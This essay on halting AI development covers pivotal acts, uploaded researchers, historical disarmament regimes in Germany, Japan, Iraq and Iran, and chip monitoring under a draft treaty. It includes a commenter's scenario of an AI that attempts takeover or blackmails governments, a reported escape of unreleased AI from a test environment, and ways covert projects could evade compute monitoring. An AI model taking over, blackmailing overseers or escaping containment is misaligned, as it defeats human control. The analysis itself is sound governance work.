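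An AI able to do this might be nearly as dangerous as the ones it was meant to prevent. Participants in the 2022 debate argued that an AI good enough at neuroscience to emulate a brain would have to be quite general, and that anyone with the computers to run emulated people at high speed could also use those computers to run superhuman AI. Arbital itself lists a sufficiently detailed brain scan as a possible catastrophe, because it might reveal the brain's algorithms and quickly lead to a misaligned AI built on them. Its hopeful example requires the large assumption that the AI can build the scanner and the emulation without ever being allowed to model human minds in much detail.

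The uploaded researchers would also need computers. If the act had destroyed the world's chips, they would have nothing to run on, and if the group had spared some for them, it would own the largest working data centre on Earth. Running the researchers faster would also help much more with theory than with experiments, because a one-month training run would seem to last more than 800 years to someone thinking at 10,000 times normal speed. Mayer wrote that there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading, and he worried that a lone upload might go mad from isolation.

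Without emulation, ordinary people would have to do the alignment research, perhaps with help from existing AI, and Scher and colleagues think this might take decades. A strike that left chip-making companies able to rebuild their factories would delay AI development by only a few years, so somebody would have to maintain the halt for most of that period.

Solving alignment would not be enough either, because a reckless developer could ignore the solution and a malicious one could reject it. Either everyone would have to adopt it, which would require enforcement, or the first aligned AI would have to be strong enough to stop the rest. A solution would make either form of control safer and perhaps gentler, but control would still be needed unless aligned AI could defend well without supervising anyone, which nobody has shown.

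### Pressure from inside

The case for buying time also assumes that people will use that time. Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that they might not, even if every outside threat is gone.

He makes the assumptions as favourable as he can. A group of people have been enhancing their own intelligence, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They launch a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes all danger from competing projects, and keeps everyone calm and sane. If a majority votes for it, the limited AI will launch a sovereign AI, one that acts on the world by its own goals. A majority can also take away members' votes. The group plans to take as long as necessary to examine the leading proposal for the sovereign AI's goals.

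The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest version of the method has changed their values. The others could discover this at any moment and take away their votes. If the changed members wait, they will lose all influence over the details of the sovereign AI, including any safeguards for things that only they care about. They may therefore prefer to push for an early launch, despite the risk that the proposal has a flaw nobody has noticed. As the cleverest people present, they may be good at persuading the rest. They could even tell the truth, or part of it, by warning that further enhancement might produce powerful minds with alien values.

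An unnoticed flaw in an AI's goal could be terrible. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In this version, simulated delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf. He says this gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and that the flaw went unnoticed for years although the proposal was well known. He also argues that being good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal does not necessarily make someone good at spotting what is wrong with the goal.

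This story is elaborate, and Cederborg gives no probability for it. He offers it to show that such paths exist, so it isn't evidence of how often a halt would end this way. His shorter second case is more persuasive because it needs nothing exotic. Suppose that a large population controls the limited AI and that launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum. One side has the votes today, but its share shrinks every year through ordinary politics, so it has a strong reason to launch now. A government expecting to lose an election, or an ageing ruler who distrusted his successors, would feel similar pressure.

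Under Arbital's definition, an event can count as a pivotal act if it drastically increases the probability of a good outcome. It does not also have to buy ample time, as one reader claimed. A pivotal act could therefore stop every rival and still leave its holder in a hurry. Preventing a rushed launch would also take a regime, directed at the holder instead of its rivals, with rules that a temporary majority could not override and people with the power to enforce them.

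### A shock that changes politics

The act might not need to stop anyone directly if it frightened governments enough to stop each other. A commenter on Mayer's essay described an AI that openly tries to take over the world, narrowly fails, and kills tens of thousands to millions of people. In the backlash, all the major powers ban further development and are prepared to use military force against any country that breaks the ban. He stressed that he was not recommending this. In his less deadly version, a partly aligned AI declares itself unsafe, proves to governments how much harm it could have done, persuades or blackmails them into a ban, and shuts itself down.

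A halt of this kind would have advantages that one imposed by a machine or a foreign saboteur would lack. Governments would use their own police and courts to enforce a policy they wanted. Engineers might report colleagues who broke the rules, and there would be no conqueror for people to resent.

Someone replying in the same discussion argued that governments which had seen an AI nearly take over would probably try to build their own, believing that the last team had been careless and they would do better. The writer guessed that the chance of the hoped-for outcome was probably less than 10 per cent. Other sceptics pointed to gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. In 2022, after a pandemic, the world still had not banned it, although everyone understands what a plague is and no vast industry depends on the research. The danger from AI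 is harder to understand, and a ban would threaten enormous profits.

The events of 2026 give the sceptics some support. Unreleased AI escaped from OpenAI's test environment and the company paused training, but governments did not impose a halt. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September. These incidents were much smaller than the disaster the commenter had in mind, so they cannot show how governments would respond to a million deaths.

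Even the successful version includes a standing threat of force against countries that defect, and each government would want proof that the others were complying. The shock would usefully make states willing to accept a regime, but they could do without one only if all of them stayed frightened and each was sure that the others were too. That fear would probably fade as the people who remembered the disaster grew old, while better methods made it cheaper to restart AI development.

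### Many institutions instead of one act

Critch would change how the world reaches safety more than the outcome itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he calls a world on a safer path a pivotal outcome and the shared route he favours for reaching it a pivotal process. His "AI immune system" would be an act if one laboratory forced it on the world, but a process if some states and companies designed its pulse emitters and others built them and installed them in various countries.

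He argues that a process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once. Presumably people could also correct an early mistake before the next piece was in place. He grants that coordinating so many parties is usually harder, and he does not predict that they will succeed. He also sets aside whether the immune system he proposes would be enough, and says it needs much more detail.

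Those details would bring much of the regime back. The finished system would have to monitor computers everywhere, its detectors would need constant revision, and somebody would have to decide when to fire. One commenter compared the emitters to missiles and asked what would happen if the system were in the US and the suspected AI in China or Russia. A false alarm would then be an attack on a foreign power. Yudkowsky's question about who would run the emitters applies equally to each owner if the system is split among several.

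A process would therefore still be a regime, but a more distributed one. That could be a considerable improvement, since a would-be tyrant would have to capture many bodies instead of one. It could also weaken the halt, because a covert project would need only one country where officials had installed no emitters or had quietly turned them off. Giving every member a veto would protect against abuse but slow responses, while letting any member act alone would speed up responses but make abuse easier.

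Critch's and Mayer's positions on this are closer than their wording suggests. When a reader complained that the word "act" implied a single deed, Mayer replied that a plan made of many small actions over a long time would count as long as it was very likely to save the world. Critch's process would count if it worked, and the institutions that carried it out would be the controlling structure.

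## What happened after earlier weapons programmes were stopped by force

Foreign governments stopped weapons programmes by force in Germany, Japan, Iraq and Iran, then tried to keep them stopped, with mixed success. Whoever enforced a halt to AI development would have a similar task.

### Germany after 1919

The German army lost the First World War but came home in good order, and the arms factories of the Ruhr were undamaged. The Treaty of Versailles cut the army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft, with no end date. Germany had to destroy the surplus itself while Allied inspectors watched. By the spring of 1922 it had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aircraft, according to a newspaper count cited in Tanner's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992).

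The inspectors belonged to the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which had about 400 officers and 1,000 support staff and could go anywhere in Germany at any time. They made 33,381 visits, about 28 a day while inspections were running. Some inspectors worked permanently in Essen's arms factories. The commission also paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden weapons they helped it find.

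But it never had a reliable starting figure. The German army had demobilised and disposed of weapons before inspections began, so the inspectors could not tell which missing weapons had been scrapped and which were hidden. At one plant in Saxony they found 600 concealed gun barrels. Friedman raised the same problem about chip declarations.

The commission also depended on the Allies agreeing. In 1921 their threat to occupy the Ruhr sped up disarmament considerably. When France and Belgium did occupy it in 1923, over unpaid reparations, Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years. Also in 1923, the Allies replaced majority voting in the commission with unanimity, which gave Britain a veto, and the work slowed. A general inspection after the crisis, with more than 2,000 visits in five months, found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases.

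Much of the secret rebuilding took place where the commission could not go. In the Soviet Union, Germany worked on tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and combat aircraft at Lipetsk. It trained submarine crews in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The German army hid the extent of its work with the Soviets from its own government. The treaty set no limit on military spending, so Germany could invest heavily in research.

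Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the secretly trained troops, who lacked heavy weapons and would not have matched the active French army even when fully mobilised. He takes the continued design and testing more seriously because it kept German industry from falling behind. An AI programme could similarly obey every limit on chips while continuing to improve its methods.

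The Allies knew about some of these violations when they ended the inspections. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army had been making aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, which left at the end of January 1927. By then Germany had signed the Locarno treaties with its neighbours and joined the League of Nations, and the Allies worried more about a German-Soviet alliance than about hidden weapons. Marshal Foch, the French commander who oversaw the inspections, announced that Germany had fully complied, but Time's *Momentous Transition* said "That is not true." The British foreign secretary was more cautious than Foch in 1928, calling the result "on the whole satisfactory and adequate", according to Hansard's *Peace Treaties Disarmament*.

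The League could still investigate in principle, but its observers had no right to inspect sites, and they had left by 1930. From 1932 Germany rearmed more or less openly, and in 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany, and its government and armed forces ceased to exist. Japan kept a government but had to obey the American occupiers, who disbanded its army and navy. Neither country had come close to building an atomic bomb.

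In October 1945 the Americans allowed the physicist Yoshio Nishina to use his two cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research, for biology and medicine. A month later the US Secretary of War ordered the destruction of every cyclotron in Japan, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. *Accelerators and Politics in Postwar Japan* describes how the physicist in charge at Kyoto protested in vain that his machine had no military use. Army engineers started work on 24 November and dumped Nishina's cyclotrons in Tokyo Bay. After American scientists complained, the Secretary of War admitted that the order had been a mistake, according to RIKEN, Nishina's institute. Officials enforcing a halt to AI would face many similar choices about equipment they did not fully understand.

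The occupiers also controlled research. In Germany, Allied Control Council Law No. 25 of April 1946 banned applied work in fields such as nuclear physics and rocketry, required permission for work in other fields, and made laboratories report regularly on their work. In Japan, the Far Eastern Commission, through which the Allies set occupation policy, prohibited atomic research in 1947. These rules were relatively easy to enforce because the occupiers had troops in each country and authority over its officials.

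Research resumed as Japan and West Germany regained their sovereignty. RIKEN, Nishina's old institute, rebuilt its smaller cyclotron at about the time the occupation ended in 1952 and completed a much larger one in 1966, according to its own history. West Germany became largely sovereign in 1955 and soon had a civil nuclear programme. Both countries eventually had the industry and expertise to make nuclear weapons.

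Neither West Germany nor Japan did so, though few formal restrictions remained. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Tanner notes that outside control of its rearmament lasted in some form until 1986. Japan's peace treaty placed no limits on its forces, though its own constitution did. The Korean War had convinced Western governments that they needed German soldiers. The US took on the defence of both countries and kept troops in them for decades, so neither had to face the Soviet Union alone.

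### Iraq from 1981 to 2003

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verify the destruction, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). The agency continued to inspect the nuclear material Iraq had declared but did not look for sites Iraq had kept secret.

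Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). The new programme began in September 1981 with its own staff and ample funds, according to an article of hers quoted by the New Statesman. The political scientist Dan Reiter estimated that the effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion (cited by RealClearWorld).

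The strike did deprive Iraq of the reactor, so it turned to enriching uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer considers a harder and slower route to a bomb. The programme was also grossly inefficient. Even so, she found that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not struck Osirak. Iraq was already at war with Iran, which might have been reason enough to want a bomb.

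In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition bombed the nuclear sites it knew about. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that it missed others because it did not know which facilities existed or where they were. The extent of Iraq's programme surprised the inspectors who came after the war.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could search undeclared sites, and they supervised the destruction of weapons directly instead of leaving it to the defeated government, as the Allies had with Germany in 1919. They had the main weapons-design centre, Al Atheer, blown up in 1992, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known weapons-usable uranium from Iraq. Economic sanctions stayed in place. Iraq still concealed documents, and many came to light only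 after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

Iraq did not restart its nuclear programme while the inspectors were away, but in October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that it had. The IAEA's inspectors returned that November, and in March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of this. The US and its allies invaded later that month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the occupiers, reported that the programme had ended in 1991 and that the group had found no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam had apparently hoped to revive it once sanctions were gone.

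The halt to Iraq's nuclear programme had therefore held for 12 years when the US went to war, partly because it believed Iraq had restarted the programme. Iraq had destroyed weapons and equipment in secret in 1991, so it could not later prove that they were gone. A government that scrapped its AI chips without witnesses would have the same difficulty.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the US hit the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had completely destroyed Iran's enrichment facilities. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated in July that the delay was one to two years. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, and the nuclear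 sites have been hit again since then, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

Before the first strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, to the level of about 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) sensibly warns against treating the old figure as a current inventory, or the lack of verification as proof that Iran has diverted any of the uranium.

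For a while, inspections partly recovered. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", Newsday reported. By November 2026, the agency could cite only a September visit to the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency's board had meanwhile referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

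The most awkward gap in the IAEA's knowledge is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing started that day and prevented the inspection, which would have shown outsiders what was there. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran stores enriched uranium, but nobody has confirmed its location.

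Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Many critics of the strikes had expected worse. But the agency is watching those sites from a distance and cannot rule out work at a place it doesn't know about.

The dispute over inspections in Iran is still unresolved. On 15 November, a deputy foreign minister said that Iran would not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he suspected inspections were meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Four days later, the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not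 demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. He also said that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The deputy minister's suspicion is self-serving, but it has some basis, because an attacker can use an inspector's report on a bombed building to decide whether to bomb it again. If a regime struck a covert AI project and then asked to inspect what remained, the owners would have the same reason to refuse.

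### The statistical evidence

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target country's progress towards a bomb. It found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

Only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and its destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. The encouraging half of the finding rests on these two cases, and scholars still disagree about Osirak. They may partly be arguing about different things, since the raid could have both forced Iraq onto a slower route and made it try much harder.

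Fuhrmann and Kreps think the two raids went as well as they did partly because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign help. France, for example, refused to keep assisting Iraq's programme after the raid. Iran had spread out its sites and trained its own experts, so in 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected that bombing it would probably not work and that it could rebuild fairly quickly. The lack of visible repairs by October 2026 counts somewhat against the prediction of quick rebuilding, although Iran has faced the threat of further attacks throughout.

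The attacks that succeeded came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they had the least justification under international law. Attacks on AI would probably involve the same trade-off. A government that struck early would face an industry with few suppliers and sites, but it would have little evidence that anyone was about to build something catastrophic.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* offers a plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has influential people who want to recover what they lost, so an attack may speed up its programme. If this also applies to AI, a strike would be most likely to backfire if it targeted the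 US or China, the two countries that a halt would most need to stop.

### Why some of the halts held

Forbidden nuclear work did not resume in occupied Germany and Japan, or in Iraq after 1991. In all three, foreigners with wide powers arrived soon after the defeat. Nobody had such access in Iraq after the 1981 strike, and the programme grew. Legal access was not enough in Germany after 1919, because the commission's inspectors could go wherever they liked only until their own governments lost interest. Inspection worked for as long as somebody was prepared to back it with troops or sanctions.

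Access does not explain why West Germany and Japan remained without nuclear weapons after the occupations ended. The most likely reason is that both had a powerful ally to protect them. Germany in the 1920s had no such ally. According to Tanner, its leaders believed that disarmament left them permanently exposed to Allied coercion and that illegal rearmament was the only answer. The occupation of the Ruhr must have strengthened that belief. Nobody offered Iraq much security after 1991 either, and its halt ended in an invasion. The Belfer Center brief similarly warns that attacks may be counterproductive in the long run unless the attackers also address the target's security concerns.

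These cases suggest that intrusive inspection can keep a programme stopped for years, and that a country which feels safe may not restart it after the inspectors leave, but there are too few cases for more than a tentative conclusion. Total defeat, a common enemy and rapid economic growth also discouraged West Germany and Japan from starting again, and nobody can say how much each of these mattered.

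### Where the comparison with AI fails

Uranium is physical and scarce, so if Iran let inspectors back in and they found all 440.9 kilograms, they could be confident that this material was not in a bomb somewhere else. Finding a file of model weights where its owner had left it would not show inspectors how many copies existed. Removing Iraq's weapons-usable uranium set its programme back even though its scientists remained. No similar step exists for weights, and inspectors who lost track of them for a year might never be able to account for every copy.

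Chips are a closer comparison to uranium because they are also physical and hard to make. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and falls little from year to year, while the number of chips needed for a given AI model falls as methods improve.

The Treaty of Versailles described German disarmament as a first step towards limits on all nations, but the other nations never followed. Tanner blames this more than the coercion itself for the failure of the postwar order. An agreed AI halt might do better by binding every country equally, which would not create the same grievance. If a single group imposed a halt and kept its own AI, the grievance would be worse than Germany's because the victims would include nearly everyone.

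In all of these cases the enforcers were also exempt from the rules they enforced. The Allies kept their armies after 1919. After 1945 the US built more atomic bombs while it stopped nuclear research in Japan, and both the US and the Soviet Union recruited German rocket engineers. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, would eventually have bound the US too, but it never took effect. Under a global halt, the US and China would have to follow the rules themselves, and no stronger country could send inspectors to check that they did. They could inspect each other if both were willing, but this check would be missing if one company or government held the only AI used for enforcement.

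## Monitoring chips and data centres for as long as the halt lasts

Inspectors enforcing an AI halt would first need a reliable count of chips, the kind of starting figure the Allies lacked in Germany. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes how inspectors might get this count and what they would then have to keep doing until the halt ended.

### The limits that inspectors would enforce

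The main cap forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more compute than the main cap allows, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people run these models but not modify them heavily.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission.

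Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft covers only clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues kept this limit and the 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. (The earlier figure of four years assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic.) The owner of a cluster just under the limit could therefore easily complete a medium-sized run without reporting it, but a forbidden run would take much longer. A lower limit would cover such clusters, but inspectors would then have to search for machines small enough to fit in a cupboard.

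### Counting the chips and gathering them

Governments would order every owner of a covered cluster to report it, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip and server makers. They would also interview the people who build and cool data centres, run sting operations against smugglers, and pay owners to hand over chips. They would start with the largest clusters because they could finish a forbidden training run soonest.

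| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For the listed sizes of 10,000 chips and below, each deadline is about as long as a cluster of that size would need for a forbidden run. Clusters between the listed sizes could finish well before their deadline. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, for example, could complete the run in less than two and a half days but might go unregistered until the tenth day. The treaty text is stricter than this timetable because it gives states 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster, though two years seems more realistic for the small ones.

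Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s would mostly stay where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move them into shared, guarded buildings, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each state would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Nobody could destroy chips unobserved, which would avoid the problem Iraq had in proving it had disarmed.

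This monitoring depends on records from manufacturers, police and tax offices. A group that had imposed a halt by force would need the same records but might get no help from the people who held them. Even with willing governments, the records would have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

States would have to rely largely on their own intelligence services to find chips that another state has hidden. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a large site needs power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had been turned into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect great difficulty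 below 100.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) were less hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report with one of the same authors. They thought that searching for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide AI chips among ordinary computers. They noted that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. They preferred to track every chip from the factory onwards. If they are right, the hypothetical covert project with 10,000 H100s would be much too small to find from above.

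### Inspections and new production

A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is long enough to wipe files but probably not to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

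The weak point of challenge inspections is that each one needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which initially consists of the US and China. Either country could therefore refuse an inspection on its own territory. The other would learn something from the refusal, but would still have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to find out what was inside the site.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the specialised memory these chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

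Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making equipment would need the approval of both the US and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a country that built a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect register of chips would not show what they were computing. Training a model and running one use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors need some way to tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart reviewed dozens of verification methods, assuming that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions. They had low confidence in their estimates of how long the methods would take to develop, and those estimates assume political determination like that of the US after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

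| Method | What it shows | Time to develop | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and chip counts | Missing or extra chips | Under a year | Foreign inspectors inside the building |
| Timed signals to known servers | A chip's rough location | 2–4 years | False answers if somebody extracts the chip's secret key |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train one large model together | Under a year | Obstructs image and video services |
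| Power and network readings against a baseline | Departures from approved work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must first read the code |
| Repeating parts of declared work | False records | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case | Whatever its designers program it to check | 2–5 years | New hardware for millions of chips |
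| Switching the chips off | That nobody is using them | Under a year | Loses all the useful work |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is the most promising method for a halt that begins soon. When thousands of chips train one model, groups of them process different data and must constantly exchange the resulting corrections to the model's weights, which takes very high bandwidth. Groups that are only answering users' questions exchange almost no data. Inspectors could therefore wire the chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. They could use cameras to check that nobody changed the cables, and would not need to see any code. But researchers are learning to train models with much less communication, and enough progress would make the method useless.

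Inspectors can get more detail by repeating declared work. The operator logs the data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights, and inspectors rerun short segments elsewhere to check that the results match. They also have to add up all the verified work and check that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, and an operator could hide other work in the difference.

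Measuring power use from outside is cheaper, but a government could disguise a training run as ordinary use by making it perhaps 20 per cent slower. The method in the table therefore begins with a period when inspectors can read the code and record what approved work looks like.

The best long-term option is probably a small secure computer sealed in a case with the AI chip. It could block unapproved work or stop the chip when a licence expired, and forcing the case open would destroy the chip. Inspectors might then not need to know where the chip was. Both sides would have to be convinced that the controls had no secret bypass. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips and still expected them to take two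 to five years. A halt imposed now would therefore have to begin with inspectors living on site. Under the draft, operators would have to switch off any chips whose work inspectors could not verify.

Even with good equipment, monitoring would have two gaps. The draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, since their owners would otherwise refuse to join, but these are obvious places for a covert project. The methods are also much better at detecting training than at detecting how people use a finished model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially without further training. Models have improved considerably since then, so a halt imposed today might require monitoring their use as well.

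### Why the caps would have to keep falling

To hold capability constant, the regime would have to lower the 10²⁴ FLOP cap as fast as methods improved:

*cap after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ (yearly improvement in methods)ᵗ*

The minimum cluster size that inspectors cover would have to fall by the same factor. The table compares two rates of improvement. The first, 3 times a year, is roughly the rate that Scher and colleagues use for the years before a halt. The second, 1.3 times a year, is the low end of what the AI Futures Project imagined for a covert project during a halt.

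| Years into the halt | Cap at 3× a year | Smallest cluster | Cap at 1.3× a year | Smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 H100s | 5.9 × 10²³ | 9.5 H100s |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 of an H100 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4.3 H100s |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 of an H100 | 7.3 × 10²² | 1.2 H100s |

At the faster rate, a single H100 would need monitoring in the third year. By the fifth, home computers could exceed the lowered cap. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can perform about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, two of them would do about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, slightly more than the cap. The threshold for asking permission would have fallen to about 4 × 10¹⁹, which one card could reach in a week. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers,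 and think it would be wrong to try.

At the slower rate, the same two cards would need about 65 years to reach the fifth-year cap. The cap would take about 21 years to fall as far as it does in five at the faster rate. Compute monitoring can therefore last for decades only if something else slows research, and even then not indefinitely. A single large discovery could also use up much of that time. The transformer's roughly sevenfold saving in compute equals about two years of progress at the faster rate and seven and a half at the slower one.

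Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Grok 4 took an estimated 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. If the cap never moved, a legal run could match Grok 4 after less than six years at the faster rate, or nearly 24 at the slower one. A government confident that models of that quality are safe might therefore argue that the cap needn't fall immediately. But a regime that waited until the whole margin was gone would have to make drastic cuts just as better methods were bringing legal runs close to producing a dangerous model.

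The inspectorate would also need to know how fast methods were improving. Partly to find this out, it would test models from approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These tests would give only a partial answer, because approved runs can use only approved methods, while a covert project would use the best methods it had.

### Worn-out chips and better devices

Over a long halt, the chips that inspectors counted at the start would wear out, but so would any they missed, which would help enforcement. One commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that most chips fail after about five years. If so, the missed chips would be useless within a decade or so, unless their owners could replace them or keep them switched off.

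But replacing the legal chips would create new chances to lose some. If there were ten million legal H100s and each lasted five years, factories would have to deliver two million new ones each year, and inspectors would have to certify the destruction of as many old ones. If one new chip in a thousand went missing, a thief could have about 10,000 working H100s after five years, as many as in the hypothetical covert project. The Executive Council could limit yearly production to replacement and "modest expansion", but any expansion would give inspectors more chips to track.

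Replacement chips could have built-in controls that allow them to run only licensed work. Over a ten-year halt, these chips could replace nearly the whole stock. Inspections could then become less intrusive, which would make them easier to sustain.

Better chips would make hidden sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts instead of 130. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023, so the site's power use would no longer make it stand out.

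Ordinary devices would become a problem even if AI methods did not improve. By speed alone, 96 RTX 4090s equal 16 H100s. If gaming cards became 1.6 times faster each year, ten would be enough after five years, and a university laboratory or gaming café could cross the 16-H100 threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient AI chips, and perhaps into consumer hardware that is good at training. Phone and games console makers would have a strong interest in keeping that restriction narrow.

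### Budgets, attention and exceptions

Staffing would probably be a much smaller expense than the burden on owners, who would face idle chips, slow connections and the risk that inspectors leak their secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Doing the same at 500 data centres would take about 1,000 people, or several times that for round-the-clock cover. The Inter-Allied commission in Germany had about 1,400 staff, so this is a manageable number.

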